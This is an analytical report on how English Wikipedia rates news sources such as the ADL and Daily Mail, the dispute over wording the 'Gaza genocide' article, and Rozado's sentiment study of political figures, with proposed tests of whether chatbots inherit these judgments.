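- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism connected with it, the ADL is generally unreliable. The stated reasons are its advocacy and its repeated publication of false or misleading statements that it did not retract.
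- On antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, it is roughly reliable, but editors should judge case by case.
- On other topics, including American extremist groups, it is generally reliable. Its database is good enough to show that a hate symbol exists, but not for details such as the symbol's history.

Editors should also attribute the ADL's labels. They can write that the ADL calls a group antisemitic, but they shouldn't call it antisemitic in Wikipedia's own voice if the ADL is their only source.

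The second ruling was milder than the press had expected. In June 2024, before the formal decision, the Jewish news agency JTA reported that an overwhelming majority of participants wanted to declare the ADL unreliable on antisemitism generally. If that count was right, the editors who closed the discussion decided against the majority, which Wikipedia's rules allow.

The ADL case was harder than the Daily Mail's because it was partly about definitions. An invented quote is false on anyone's view, but whether a protest is antisemitic depends on what the word means, and people in this conflict disagree about that. Suppose the ADL publishes its definition, applies it consistently and counts 300 incidents, while a critic using a narrower definition counts 100. The ADL's figure would mislead a reader who assumed the narrower definition, but it wouldn't be an error like a wrong date. Editors who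 treat it as an error have partly settled the dispute that the ADL was reporting on. The complaint about unretracted false statements doesn't have this problem, provided that the statements were false under any reasonable definition.

More than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the decision, and Greenblatt said that the ADL had been "silenced". The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League* replied that editors had downgraded the organization, not banned it, and that press reports overstated the severity. Even an opinion piece in The Forward that urged the ADL to admit its mistakes had to be corrected because it misstated the topics on which editors considered the ADL unreliable. A language model trained on such coverage could easily learn, wrongly, that Wikipedia rejects the ADL altogether.

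### What happens to citations afterward

Editors act on the ratings. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, studied 54 deprecated or blacklisted domains. The share of English articles citing at least one of them fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17%, or about 11,000 articles, by March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing sites from an outside list of 791 dubious domains stayed at 0.65%, so a general cleanup of references probably doesn't explain the drop.

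They also measured how long a citation lasted before someone removed it. The median was 146 days in the year before a source received one of the two worst ratings and 45 days in the year after. The ratings may have prompted removals, but editors tend to rate a source when it is already attracting attention, which might have prompted some removals anyway. In the most-viewed articles, the share of citations to such sources had started falling in 2016, two years before the list existed. The main analysis left out the Daily Mail and The Sun because the researchers judged that editors had not reached a definite consensus on them, so it doesn't show how well the best-known ruling worked.

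D'Ignazi and colleagues found that a program could often predict a source's rating from editing records alone, such as how long citations to the source survived and whether registered users removed them. On English articles about climate change, it identified 83% of the sources that editors rated unreliable. This result is partly circular, since editors remove citations because of the ratings. But because the ratings affect which citations survive, a web filter trained on Wikipedia's references could partly reflect them even if its developers never consulted the list of ratings.

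Other language editions often differ from the English one on which sources are reliable. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) looked for source lists across more than 300 editions and found them in 12, only six of which were actively maintained. The Russian list had 60 domains, 15% of which also appeared on the English list. The Swedish list had 51, with a 55% overlap. Editors in 181 editions still cited the Daily Mail. The news site lenta.ru, which English editors have blacklisted, was common in Russian articles.

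Some discouraged sources spread through translation. Among Uzbek Wikipedia articles that cited a discouraged source, 73% had started as translations, compared with less than 5% in large editions such as German and Japanese. A volunteer who translates an article may copy a weak citation along with the text, and small editions have few editors to catch it.

Wikipedia therefore has no single verdict on a source for AI to inherit. A model trained on 20 language editions, as the first LLaMA was, learns from some articles whose editors rejected a newspaper and others whose editors relied on it.

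### Accuracy or politics?

The source ratings are part of a longer change in how editors understand neutrality. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that English Wikipedia went from tolerating fringe claims to openly rejecting them, without any outside force causing the change. Editors could read the neutrality rule as requiring them to present a conspiracy theory and its critics side by side, or to follow the best sources and call the theory false. Editors who preferred the second reading won some early disputes. Their opponents grew discouraged and left, or administrators banned them, so the winners faced less opposition in later disputes, and their reading eventually became standard practice.

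Steinsson regards the result as a more reliable encyclopedia, and on pseudoscience that seems right. His account is less reassuring about politics, because his "pro-fringe camp" consisted of editors more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". The mechanism would work equally well on cranks and conservatives, and that grouping makes it hard to tell how many of each Wikipedia lost.

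In June 2026 Wikipedia barred its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had been recruiting followers to help change its rules on representing viewpoints, religions and parties. The volunteer editor Britta Gustafson argued in one of Techdirt's *Wikipedia stories* that Sanger's proposal was permissible but that his way of promoting it broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. Even if she is right, the ban leaves one fewer prominent critic in Wikipedia's internal debates.

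Conservative critics say the ratings are political. Olohan (2025), writing for the conservative Media Research Center in *Wikipedia Co-Founder Jimmy Wales Defends Blacklist Previously Exposed by MRC*, says the list is effectively a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. Hoft (2026) reports in *EXCLUSIVE REPORT* that editors allowed 37 of 75 left-leaning outlets but only 2 of 75 right-leaning ones.

These numbers are weak evidence. Hoft runs The Gateway Pundit, which editors deprecated, so he is a party to the dispute. The result also depends on which 75 outlets he picked. The Wall Street Journal, The Daily Telegraph and The Australian all have right-leaning opinion pages and the top rating, so those three alone would exceed his total. Most importantly, he offered no measure of accuracy. If right-leaning outlets in the sample published more false stories, a fair process would give them worse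 ratings.

Defenders of the list say that this is what happened. They can point out that editors deprecated the left-wing page Occupy Democrats, using the Daily Mail decision as a model, and rate the left-wing outlets AlterNet and CounterPunch generally unreliable. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors also consider the fact-checking site Check Your Fact generally reliable, even though they deprecated its owner, the conservative outlet The Daily Caller. These examples show that editors don't sort sources by politics alone, but a right-leaning outlet may still need fewer mistakes to get the same bad rating.

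Evidence about citations gives the critics some support. In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza (2022) found that the news sources cited in English articles have a moderate but systematic liberal lean, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability. However, they studied which outlets editors cite, and editors may cite The New York Times more than an equally accurate conservative paper simply because it covers more subjects. Their adjustment is also only as good as the reliability scores they used, which reflect an outside rater's judgments.

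In *Reliable Sources* (2024), the pseudonymous writer Tracing Woodgrains raised a different complaint, arguing that a veteran administrator had used Wikipedia's sourcing rules to pursue personal grudges, in part by pushing for restrictions on outlets and then removing citations to them in bulk. One person can't easily control a discussion among 84 or 120 editors, but anyone with enough time can remove thousands of citations and choose which outlets and articles to start with. Citations to two outlets with the same rating could therefore be removed at very different rates. An audit of removals would test this better than an audit of ratings, by comparing how quickly citations to equally rated left- and right-leaning outlets disappeared and how many of the removals each editor made.

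To separate the effects of accuracy and politics on the ratings, researchers would need error rates that don't depend on anyone's overall opinion of an outlet. They could choose outlets before looking up their ratings, draw random factual claims from each, and remove the outlets' names. Checkers of differing politics could then compare the claims with court records, official statistics and recordings instead of other newspapers. The main test would be to compare the ratings of left- and right-leaning outlets with similar error rates. The defenders would be right about accuracy if the ratings were also similar, but the critics would have a strong case if the right-leaning outlets were still rated worse. The researchers would have to count fabrications separately from small slips, since editors reasonably treat an invented interview as worse than a misspelled name.

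### Do models rate sources as Wikipedia does?

A chatbot that searches the web has to choose which pages to rely on, so how it rates a newspaper can affect its answers even when nobody asks about the newspaper. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.1 the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. All three models have since been superseded. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on criteria such as accuracy and correction policies.

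The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They were less consistent on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected a third of them. The researchers also compared the models' ratings of 977 of the sites with those from Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. The models matched more than 90% of its high and low ratings but disagreed on the middle group. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these sites unreliable, while Gemini divided them about evenly.

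Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers compared samples of 40 outlets from each group and repeated the draw 10,000 times, so the difference doesn't come from having more outlets of one kind.

The study gives little reason to connect this with the complaints about Wikipedia's list, because the models may have been responding to the homepages. When asked which words had influenced them, they often listed "trump", "deep state" and "fake news" for sites they rejected. A reliable conservative outlet that writes a lot about Donald Trump might use similar vocabulary to an unreliable one. If the models' answers did reflect an opinion from training, it could have come from years of newspaper articles about other newspapers.

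The study also didn't compare the models with Wikipedia. The models' agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check doesn't show that they agree with Wikipedia, because D'Ignazi and colleagues found that an index based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings matched Wikipedia's list only loosely. At most, the study shows that the models resemble professional raters, who may have relied on the same evidence as Wikipedia's editors.

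A better test of resemblance would use sources on which Wikipedia's editors and other raters disagree. The ADL is a good candidate because few other raters would share Wikipedia's pattern of treating it as reliable on American extremist groups, unreliable on Gaza and questionable on antisemitism. But a model that matched this pattern might have learned it from the same reports the editors read. Researchers would also have to check whether a model applies Wikipedia's verdicts or only repeats them, since it might correctly state that Wikipedia deprecated the Daily Mail and still rely on the Mail's account of a court case.

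An experiment could test for inheritance directly. Researchers would invent a few hundred newspapers, such as the Port Ellery Courier, and write an entry for each in the style of the perennial sources list. They would make two versions of the list, rating each newspaper generally reliable in one and generally unreliable in the other, with half the newspapers rated reliable in each version. They would then further train two copies of an existing model, each on a different version mixed with the same ordinary text.

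Next, they would show both copies two conflicting news reports, one from the Courier and one from a paper with no rating, and ask what happened. If only the copy trained on the good rating tended to give the Courier's version, the ratings would have caused the difference. This question is more useful than asking the models to rate the Courier, because they could repeat a memorized rating without ever applying it.

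The result would probably exaggerate what happens in practice. The real list is a page for editors, so a developer who uses only Wikipedia's articles would leave it out, though the training data might still include copies from other websites. Most of a ruling's influence would then have to come through the articles, where editors have dropped claims or replaced them with another newspaper's version. A second experiment could leave out the list and change only those passages. Real newspapers also have reputations outside Wikipedia. Critics had attacked the Daily Mail's accuracy for years before 2017, so a model might distrust it just as much even if Wikipedia's editors had voted the other way.

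## The "Gaza genocide" article: a dispute over wording

Editors of English Wikipedia's article on the charge that Israel committed genocide in Gaza have fought for years over how to word one sentence, even when they accept the same sources. They disagree about whether the article should call Israel's conduct genocide in Wikipedia's voice or attribute that conclusion to the people and organizations that have reached it. The war in Gaza began after Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the territory, led an attack on October 7, 2023, that killed more than 1,100 people in Israel. The recorded death toll in Gaza had passed 74,000 by November 2026.

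### From "allegations" to "Gaza genocide"

In the spring of 2024 the article's title was "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". On May 3 editors began to discuss a shorter one. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) reports that roughly 23 editors supported "Gaza genocide question", 26 "Gaza genocide accusation" and 32 "Gaza genocide". Some editors backed both of the softer titles, so those two had fewer than 49 supporters between them. Joe Roe, the editor who closed the discussion, later put the split at around 31 to 27 in favor of "Gaza genocide".

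Supporters argued that reliable sources used this phrase more than any other and that scholars had reached a consensus. Some of their evidence was weak. In one poll they cited, a third of Middle East scholars called Israel's actions genocide and 41% called them major war crimes "akin to genocide". A third is well short of a consensus, though experts on the Middle East aren't necessarily experts on genocide. Opponents said that an unqualified "genocide" broke Wikipedia's rule against judgmental titles because many sources disputed it.

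Roe found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide". He gave less weight to comments that denied the genocide without citing any policy, and he thought nobody had convincingly rebutted the supporters' analysis of sources. He found no consensus on whether the title was neutral. If he had found no consensus overall, the "Allegations" title would normally have stayed. An editor challenged the decision on July 22, but the new title survived.

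Supporters of the title "Gaza genocide" argued in part that a title doesn't assert anything. Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life" without claiming that aliens exist. Roe explained that supporters took the title as a mention of the phrase, while opponents thought it used the phrase to describe events. The article's text at the time fitted the supporters' reading, since its opening sentence, as Jewish Journal reported, attributed the accusation of genocide to experts, governments, UN agencies and campaign groups.

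Editors later dropped that attribution. By November 2025 the article described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attribution, as Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) pointed out. This was a bigger step than changing the title, because an editor who had defended "Gaza genocide" as a mere mention of a phrase couldn't defend a sentence about what Israel was doing the same way. That sentence needed much stronger agreement among the sources.

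By then the agreement was stronger. After editors had changed the title, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch published their conclusions in December 2024, followed in 2025 by the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem in July, the International Association of Genocide Scholars in August and a UN commission of inquiry in September.

Critics also saw a double standard, because in 2024 a companion article kept the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas-led attack on Israel". An editor who had moderated the topic told Jewish Journal that the difference could be fair if scholars applied the word "genocide" to one case and not the other. Anyone could check this by surveying the sources for both articles in the same way.

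### The lock and Jimmy Wales's statement

The new title, and the addition of Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides, set off intense edit wars, according to NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025). On October 28, 2025, the administrator ScottishFinnishRadish locked the page so that only administrators could edit it. The lock was to last until November 4 or until editors resolved their disputes, according to The Verge's *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*.

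Some news outlets blamed the lock on Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder. Al Jazeera had to correct its article, *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025). Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) explained in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame* that Wales had not been an administrator for some time. Their article appeared in The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another.

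Wales joined the argument on November 2, five days into the lock. In answer to a CNN interviewer, he had called the article "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time". On the talk page he wrote that it took sides in a continuing controversy. The Jewish Chronicle reported that he also mentioned leading a working group on neutrality. He proposed a different kind of opening, quoted in Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*: "Multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies have described or rejected" the characterization of Israel's actions as genocide. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, made a similar complaint on November 4.

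Other editors were not persuaded. Cortador drew a comparison with belief in a flat Earth, and Darouet brought up political pressure. The Wikimedia Foundation didn't take Wales's side either. Its spokesperson called him "one of hundreds of thousands of editors" and said he was expressing his own views.

In December the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a Muslim civil rights group, and about 40 other organizations asked the foundation's trustees and Wikipedia's editors to reject both founders' proposals. Their letter, *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (CAIR, 2025), quoted Wales calling himself "a strong supporter of Israel" and noted that he had received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. These objections would be serious if Wales could impose his wording, but he can only argue for it, so the objections that matter are those to his argument.

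Wales's proposal has not prevailed. In late 2026 the article still opened by describing the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction" of the Palestinian people, and the summary box at the top listed the State of Israel as the perpetrator. Israel's denial appeared in the fourth paragraph of the introduction, along with a note that some academics and countries challenge the finding.

### Whose agreement counts?

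Both sides accept that editors should attribute seriously contested claims, but they disagree about how to apply the rule. The argument for Wikipedia's voice runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether a claim is contested, editors should look at the best-qualified sources. On genocide, these are genocide scholars, UN investigators and human rights organizations.
2. Those sources largely agree that Israel has committed genocide.
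3. Denials from Israel and its allies carry little weight, because governments accused of genocide rarely admit it.
4. Attribution would therefore make a widely accepted finding look like one opinion among several, which is false balance.

The argument for attribution is:

1. Genocide is a crime with a legal definition, so editors should consider what courts and governments have concluded as well as what experts think.
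2. No court has finally ruled on whether Israel committed it.
3. Several governments and some scholars reject the finding.
4. The claim is therefore seriously contested, and stating it in Wikipedia's voice takes a side.

The factual claims in these arguments are compatible. Most of the specialist bodies that have published a conclusion can agree while some scholars dissent and a court has yet to rule.

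The evidence of agreement is substantial, but CAIR's list of supporting statements is uneven. Amnesty International and B'Tselem accused Israel of genocide outright. In the passage CAIR quotes, Human Rights Watch accused Israel of extermination, a crime against humanity, and used the narrower phrase "acts of genocide". CAIR lists DAWN, an advocacy group, as an authority, but DAWN also signed the letter. The UN commission is independent and doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. The UN accused Israel again in June 2026, of deliberately targeting children, which Israel denied, as *Völkermordvorwurf gegen Israel* (2026) in the German newspaper taz reported.

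A list of published findings also leaves out unconvinced specialists who haven't published on the question. A survey of genocide scholars and international lawyers, chosen without regard to their views on Gaza, would measure agreement better.

The International Court of Justice has not made a final ruling on whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza. South Africa brought the case in December 2023. The following month the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, without deciding whether any had occurred. The case will probably continue until at least 2029.

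Much of the case depends on intent. The 1948 Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Raz Segal, an Israeli-American genocide scholar, called the bombing a "textbook case of genocide" within days of its start. He saw evidence of intent in the Israeli defense minister's order to besiege Gaza, according to GBH's *A question of intent* (2025). Israel replies that it has been trying to destroy Hamas and free hostages. People could therefore agree about the deaths and the destroyed hospitals but disagree about whether to call it genocide.

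The remaining premises concern whose agreement counts, which no survey or court record can settle. Editors can at least check whether they would accept the same standard in other cases. The International Court of Justice did not hold any state responsible for committing genocide until November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar. If editors had to wait for such a ruling, they couldn't state the Armenian genocide as fact, although few historians outside Turkey dispute it. So the lack of a ruling can't be decisive on its own.

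The Armenian case doesn't prove that experts' agreement is enough for Gaza, though. Historians have had a century to examine the Armenian genocide, whereas specialists reached their conclusions about Gaza within about two years, mostly during the war. Cortador and CAIR both compared the dispute to one over a flat Earth. That comparison is worse, because some qualified scholars reject the conclusion that Israel committed genocide in Gaza, and a case is still pending before an international court.

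The charge of false balance is a good objection to Wales's sentence, because "described or rejected" leaves out who is on each side and how many, but it's a weaker objection to attribution in general. Editors could write that a UN commission, leading human rights groups and many genocide scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide, that Israel and some scholars reject this, and that the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled. This would be clumsier than the current opening, but supporters of either argument could check every part of it, and readers would learn how opinion is divided. Defenders of the current wording could fairly ask whether editors would then have to attribute the claim for every genocide that a government denies. A reasonable answer is that they should while qualified scholars remain divided, but not because of a government's denial alone.

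### What the Arbitration Committee decided

The Arbitration Committee had dealt with the wider conflict among editors before Wales intervened. "Palestine-Israel articles 5" was its fifth case on the subject since 2008. Editors submitted evidence in late 2024, including an analysis of 12 long arguments on the Zionism article's talk page. Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, reported that someone had offered these arguments as a "microcosm" of the whole topic's problems.

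In January 2025 the committee barred eight editors from the topic. Six were pro-Palestinian and two pro-Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The misconduct in the case included repeated reverting, personal insults, misrepresenting sources and unilaterally closing a debate to lock in a change. Arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the whole site, but imposed a suspended ban that would let them act quickly if there was more trouble, according to *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025).

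The committee also created a "balanced editing restriction", which limits an editor to making at most a third of their edits in any 30 days about the Arab–Israeli conflict. Administrators can impose it on editors who concentrate heavily on the topic, even if they have broken no rules. This makes it harder for a few devoted people to dominate hundreds of articles, but it could also keep away some of the people who know the subject best.

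None of this settled whether the article should call Israel's actions genocide, because the committee can't rule on content. The bans could still have affected later discussions, since removing six people from one side and two from the other would matter in a dispute as close as 31 to 27, if all eight would have taken part. But the unattributed opening was in place in November 2025, ten months after the bans, and was still there a year later, so it didn't depend on continued support from the six barred editors, whatever part they had played earlier.

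### Accusations of coordination, and a letter from Congress

Critics of Wikipedia's coverage say an organized group is behind it. In 2024 the online publication Pirate Wires accused about 40 "pro-Hamas" editors of hijacking the topic. The ADL, which editors had by then downgraded as a source, put the number of editors at 30 in March 2025. That October, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to the foundation that a coordinated group had made more than 1.5 million edits in a decade.

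Some coordination probably did occur. During the public arbitration case, the committee was also considering a separate one based on private evidence. Bri cites a December 2024 Jerusalem Post article whose headline reports that Wikipedia had suspended pro-Palestinian editors for coordinating behind the scenes. The larger claims are harder to assess, because people who care about the same conflict will edit the same pages and take the same side without planning to. A total of 1.5 million edits also doesn't show how many changed a disputed claim. Private messages would be much better evidence, as would a pattern of editors joining obscure discussions together soon after they opened.

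Pro-Palestinian groups make the opposite accusation. NationofChange said organized public relations efforts have long tried to shape Wikipedia's coverage of Israel. CAIR called on Wales, Sanger and the foundation's trustees to disclose any pressure from Israeli officials or pro-Israel groups, but its letter gave no example of such pressure on them. In one public pro-Israel campaign, the blogger behind The Wikipedia Flood, which documents perceived anti-Israel editing, told Jewish Journal that more people on the pro-Israel side should edit.

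In August 2025 two Republicans in the US House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the foundation on behalf of the House Oversight Committee (2025). They were investigating whether foreign governments or academic institutions had organized efforts to manipulate articles. They asked for six sets of records going back to January 2023, including the Arbitration Committee's records of conduct disputes, the foundation's analyses of bias about Israel and antisemitism, and the names, IP addresses and other identifying information of editors the arbitrators had acted against. Comer and Mace relied partly on the ADL's report. They also cited research from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, on pro-Russian efforts to manipulate Wikipedia and other sources used to train chatbots.

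Democrats had raised similar concerns earlier that year. In a letter, Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz and other members of Congress asked whether the foundation had investigated if prolific editors were secretly working for Iran or Hamas (Office of Rep. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025).

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the Republican inquiry as an attempt to identify editors who had portrayed Israel negatively, but the request covered editors whom the arbitrators had acted against on any subject. It would therefore have included the two barred pro-Israel editors. The request could still scare off volunteers of any opinion, because someone who writes about a war under a pseudonym has good reason to stop if losing an arbitration case could reveal their name to Congress.

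The foundation first said it was reviewing the request, according to a CNN story carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). The deadline was September 10. On October 23 the foundation said it had responded and was in regular contact with the committee's staff. The next day a committee spokesman said the foundation was engaging but "has not satisfied document production at this time", according to JNS's *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*. These statements are compatible, and it is unclear from them whether the foundation handed over anyone's name.

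### Do chatbots repeat the wording?

No one seems to have published a test of whether Wikipedia's wording affects how chatbots answer when asked if Israel committed genocide in Gaza. Semafor presented the editing dispute as important partly because chatbots get so much of their information from Wikipedia. That reliance makes an effect plausible and worth testing, but doesn't show that there is one.

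The closest study is by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers. It asked ChatGPT the same questions from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain, covering Israel's conduct in Gaza, international law and war crimes. According to Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, answers in Israel emphasized self-defense and terrorism, while those in Spain relied on human rights language and sources such as Amnesty International and the newspaper El País. American answers drew on sources including The Washington Post and Pew Research.

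If these results are right, one English Wikipedia article doesn't determine what ChatGPT tells everyone about Gaza. But Ynet's report contains no figures, and the study apparently didn't separate the effects of a user's location and language. Whitebox also has a commercial interest in the idea that countries should manage how chatbots describe them.

Other research also found that ChatGPT could give people different information about armed conflicts depending on the language they used. The University of Zurich warned in a summary that Hebrew speakers could come away with a lower estimate of how many people airstrikes on Gaza had killed than Arabic speakers would.

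*High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested older chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine. When asked in English about specific atrocities against Poles, Google's Bard included moral judgments in over 80% of its answers, about four times as often as in Russian. ChatGPT varied less between languages, but its answers on the same topic were inconsistent, with about half including moral judgments. A screenshot of one chatbot calling Gaza a genocide, or refusing to, is therefore very weak evidence.

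Comparing an old model with a new one wouldn't isolate Wikipedia's effect either. Suppose a model trained on text up to early 2024 attributes the charge of genocide to those who make it, while one trained on text up to late 2025 states it as fact. Wikipedia dropped its attribution between those dates, but Amnesty International, the genocide scholars' association and the UN commission also published their conclusions then. The newer model could have learned from those conclusions, or from thousands of news stories about them.

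Researchers could run an inexpensive controlled test of retrieval. They would save the current article and make three copies that differ only in the opening: one with the attributed sentence from 2024, one with Wales's proposal, and one that reports how opinion is divided. They would give a chatbot one version at a time, with the same few news stories and UN documents, and ask whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza. They would also need a run with no Wikipedia article. With five conditions, five languages and 100 tries of each combination, the test would produce 2,500 answers per chatbot.

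If the chatbot called it genocide as fact in 60 of 100 tries with the current opening and in 20 with the 2024 opening, it would have partly inherited the editors' choice. If it almost always attributed the charge to others, whatever the article said, its developers probably trained it to be cautious about disputed politics, and the editors' wording would matter little.

The languages are worth including because each Wikipedia edition decides its own wording, but a chatbot may not use the edition in the user's language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a chatbot that retrieved an English-language page to answer a question based on a BBC Hindi story, and got the answer wrong. The wording chosen by English Wikipedia's editors could reach someone asking in Hebrew or Arabic the same way. Researchers could test this by changing only the English article and checking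 whether answers in the other languages change too.

Researchers could use edit wars to test live chatbots, because the findings of courts and scholars mostly stay the same while editors switch an opening sentence back and forth over a few days. They could ask a chatbot with web search the same question every hour and record which pages it opened, much as the Stanford researchers recorded every web address in 12,600 answers. They could then match each answer to the version of the article online at the time, allowing for search engines that store old copies. Repeating the question while the page is locked would show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

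Testing the effect of pretraining would require training two copies of an open model further, one on the current article and one on an attributed version. Each copy should also train on machine-written questions and answers based on its version. A question based on the current summary box might be "Who carried out the Gaza genocide?", which assumes the verdict.

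## Rozado's study of political figures: is there a slant, and do models share it?

The dispute over the Gaza article was about the wording of one page. To find out whether Wikipedia leans one way across politics as a whole, researchers have to score thousands of passages by computer. David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, did this by counting positive and negative mentions of public figures. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, he found that English Wikipedia mentions right-leaning figures more negatively than left-leaning ones. He also found traces of the same pattern in an OpenAI model.

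The gap in Wikipedia is probably real, at least for American politicians. It is much less clear that editors' bias caused it, and the evidence that the model got it from Wikipedia is weak.

### What Rozado measured

Rozado started with 1,628 terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organizations. To avoid hand-picking them, he took most from existing lists, such as the members of the 117th US Congress. Many politicians appear twice, for example as "Bernie Sanders" and "Senator Sanders", so the study covers fewer people than terms.

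Rozado searched an October 2022 copy of English Wikipedia for paragraphs containing the terms and sampled up to about 200 paragraphs for each term. He then had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model since superseded, label about 175,000 mentions as positive, neutral or negative. A positive mention counted as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. A senator with 20 positive, 70 neutral and 10 negative mentions would have an average score of 0.1.

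As a check, Rozado scored 24 terms whose connotations almost nobody disputes. Nelson Mandela came out positive and Joseph Goebbels negative. A second sample of paragraphs gave results similar to the first.

Left-leaning names scored higher among US presidents, Supreme Court justices, senators, House members, governors, journalists and news organizations, and among prime ministers of Western countries. Rozado found no meaningful gap among British members of Parliament or American think tanks. When he had the model label emotions instead, right-leaning names were associated with more anger and disgust, and left-leaning names with more joy.

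Rozado calls the overall tendency "mild to moderate" but describes the effect sizes for most groups as substantial. He measures effect size with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. If nearly all senators scored between 0 and 0.2, a gap of 0.1 would be large by this measure, even though it could come from ten mentions in every hundred being neutral instead of positive.

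Some of the groups are very small. There were only four Democratic and four Republican presidents from Jimmy Carter to Joe Biden, so Donald Trump alone could account for much of that gap. Rozado's method also couldn't always distinguish George H. W. Bush from George W. Bush. The results for Congress are firmer because they cover hundreds of people, though counting a senator's two names as separate observations makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

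### Does harsher sentiment mean bias?

A sentiment score reflects both what happened and how editors described it. If one governor went to prison for bribery and another didn't, even a neutral article about the first would contain more negative passages. Johnson and colleagues warn that sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral account of someone's death from a loaded description of something harmless. They recommend using it only on closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites.

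Rozado published his passages and labels. Bayer (2024), in a Signpost review also titled *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, reproduced the labels for the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. The model labeled one mention negative, apparently because the passage described a labor union's clashes with the institute. It gave a positive label to a paragraph that described a former officeholder's board memberships, including one at a chamber music foundation, and mentioned in passing that she was a fellow of the institute. Neither passage praises or criticizes the institute. These examples show that a score can change without any slant in the writing, but they are too few to show how common such labels are.

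Rozado considers one explanation of this kind, that right-leaning figures say more negative things and Wikipedia merely reports them. He doubts it, partly because studies disagree on whether conservatives are more prone to negative emotions. He had also told the model to judge how the text used the name, so that a politician's own angry words wouldn't count. That is a reasonable reply about quotations, but it doesn't cover scandals, lawsuits or hostile press coverage. Bayer mentions another possibility, that Republicans in Congress have moved further from the center than Democrats since the 1970s and that more polarizing politicians attract more negative coverage.

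The result for British MPs is some evidence against a general hostility to the right, which should have lowered Conservatives' scores too. Rozado suggests that Britain is less polarized than the United States. If so, the American gap may partly reflect American politics. But he also notes that many MPs may share names with people outside politics, which could have hidden a gap. Western leaders' scores did not consistently follow party either. Tony Abbott had the lowest score and Scott Morrison was roughly tied for the highest, though both led Australia's conservative Liberal Party.

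Bayer mainly objects to Rozado's baseline, which treats equal average sentiment as neutral. Wikipedia's rules allow a gap in sentiment if reliable sources show the same gap. Also, eight of the ten groups of people and organizations were American, and an encyclopedia with editors and sources from many countries needn't match the midpoint of American politics.

Even if these objections hold, editors could still be responsible for any slant, because they choose the sources. Yang and Colavizza found that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal. A better test would compare each passage with the source it cites, then with accurate reporting that editors didn't use. If the passage were harsher than its source, the editors' wording would be at fault. If it matched its source but was harsher than the unused reporting, the problem would be their choice of sources.

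### Did the annotator bring its own slant?

Rozado justified using a language model to label text by citing evidence that the best models do so more accurately than crowd workers. Bayer points out that Rozado apparently skipped the usual check of a sample of the labels against those of human experts. Recognizing Goebbels as a negative figure is much easier than judging a paragraph about a state governor.

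*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that language models used as sentiment raters consistently favored left, center-left and centrist politicians and were more negative about right and far-right ones. The models included GPT-4o mini, a successor to the one Rozado used. An annotator with this bias could find a sentiment gap between the parties even in text that treats them identically.

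The annotator's slant probably didn't create the whole gap, because Rozado also measured associations without an annotator. He looked at which words Wikipedia uses in similar contexts, and in most groups left-leaning names were again closer to positive words. That method can't show whether the gap comes from the events described or from Wikipedia's wording either. To measure the annotator's slant, someone could swap Democratic and Republican names in the published passages and have the model label them again. This would take few resources, but no published replication appears to have done it.

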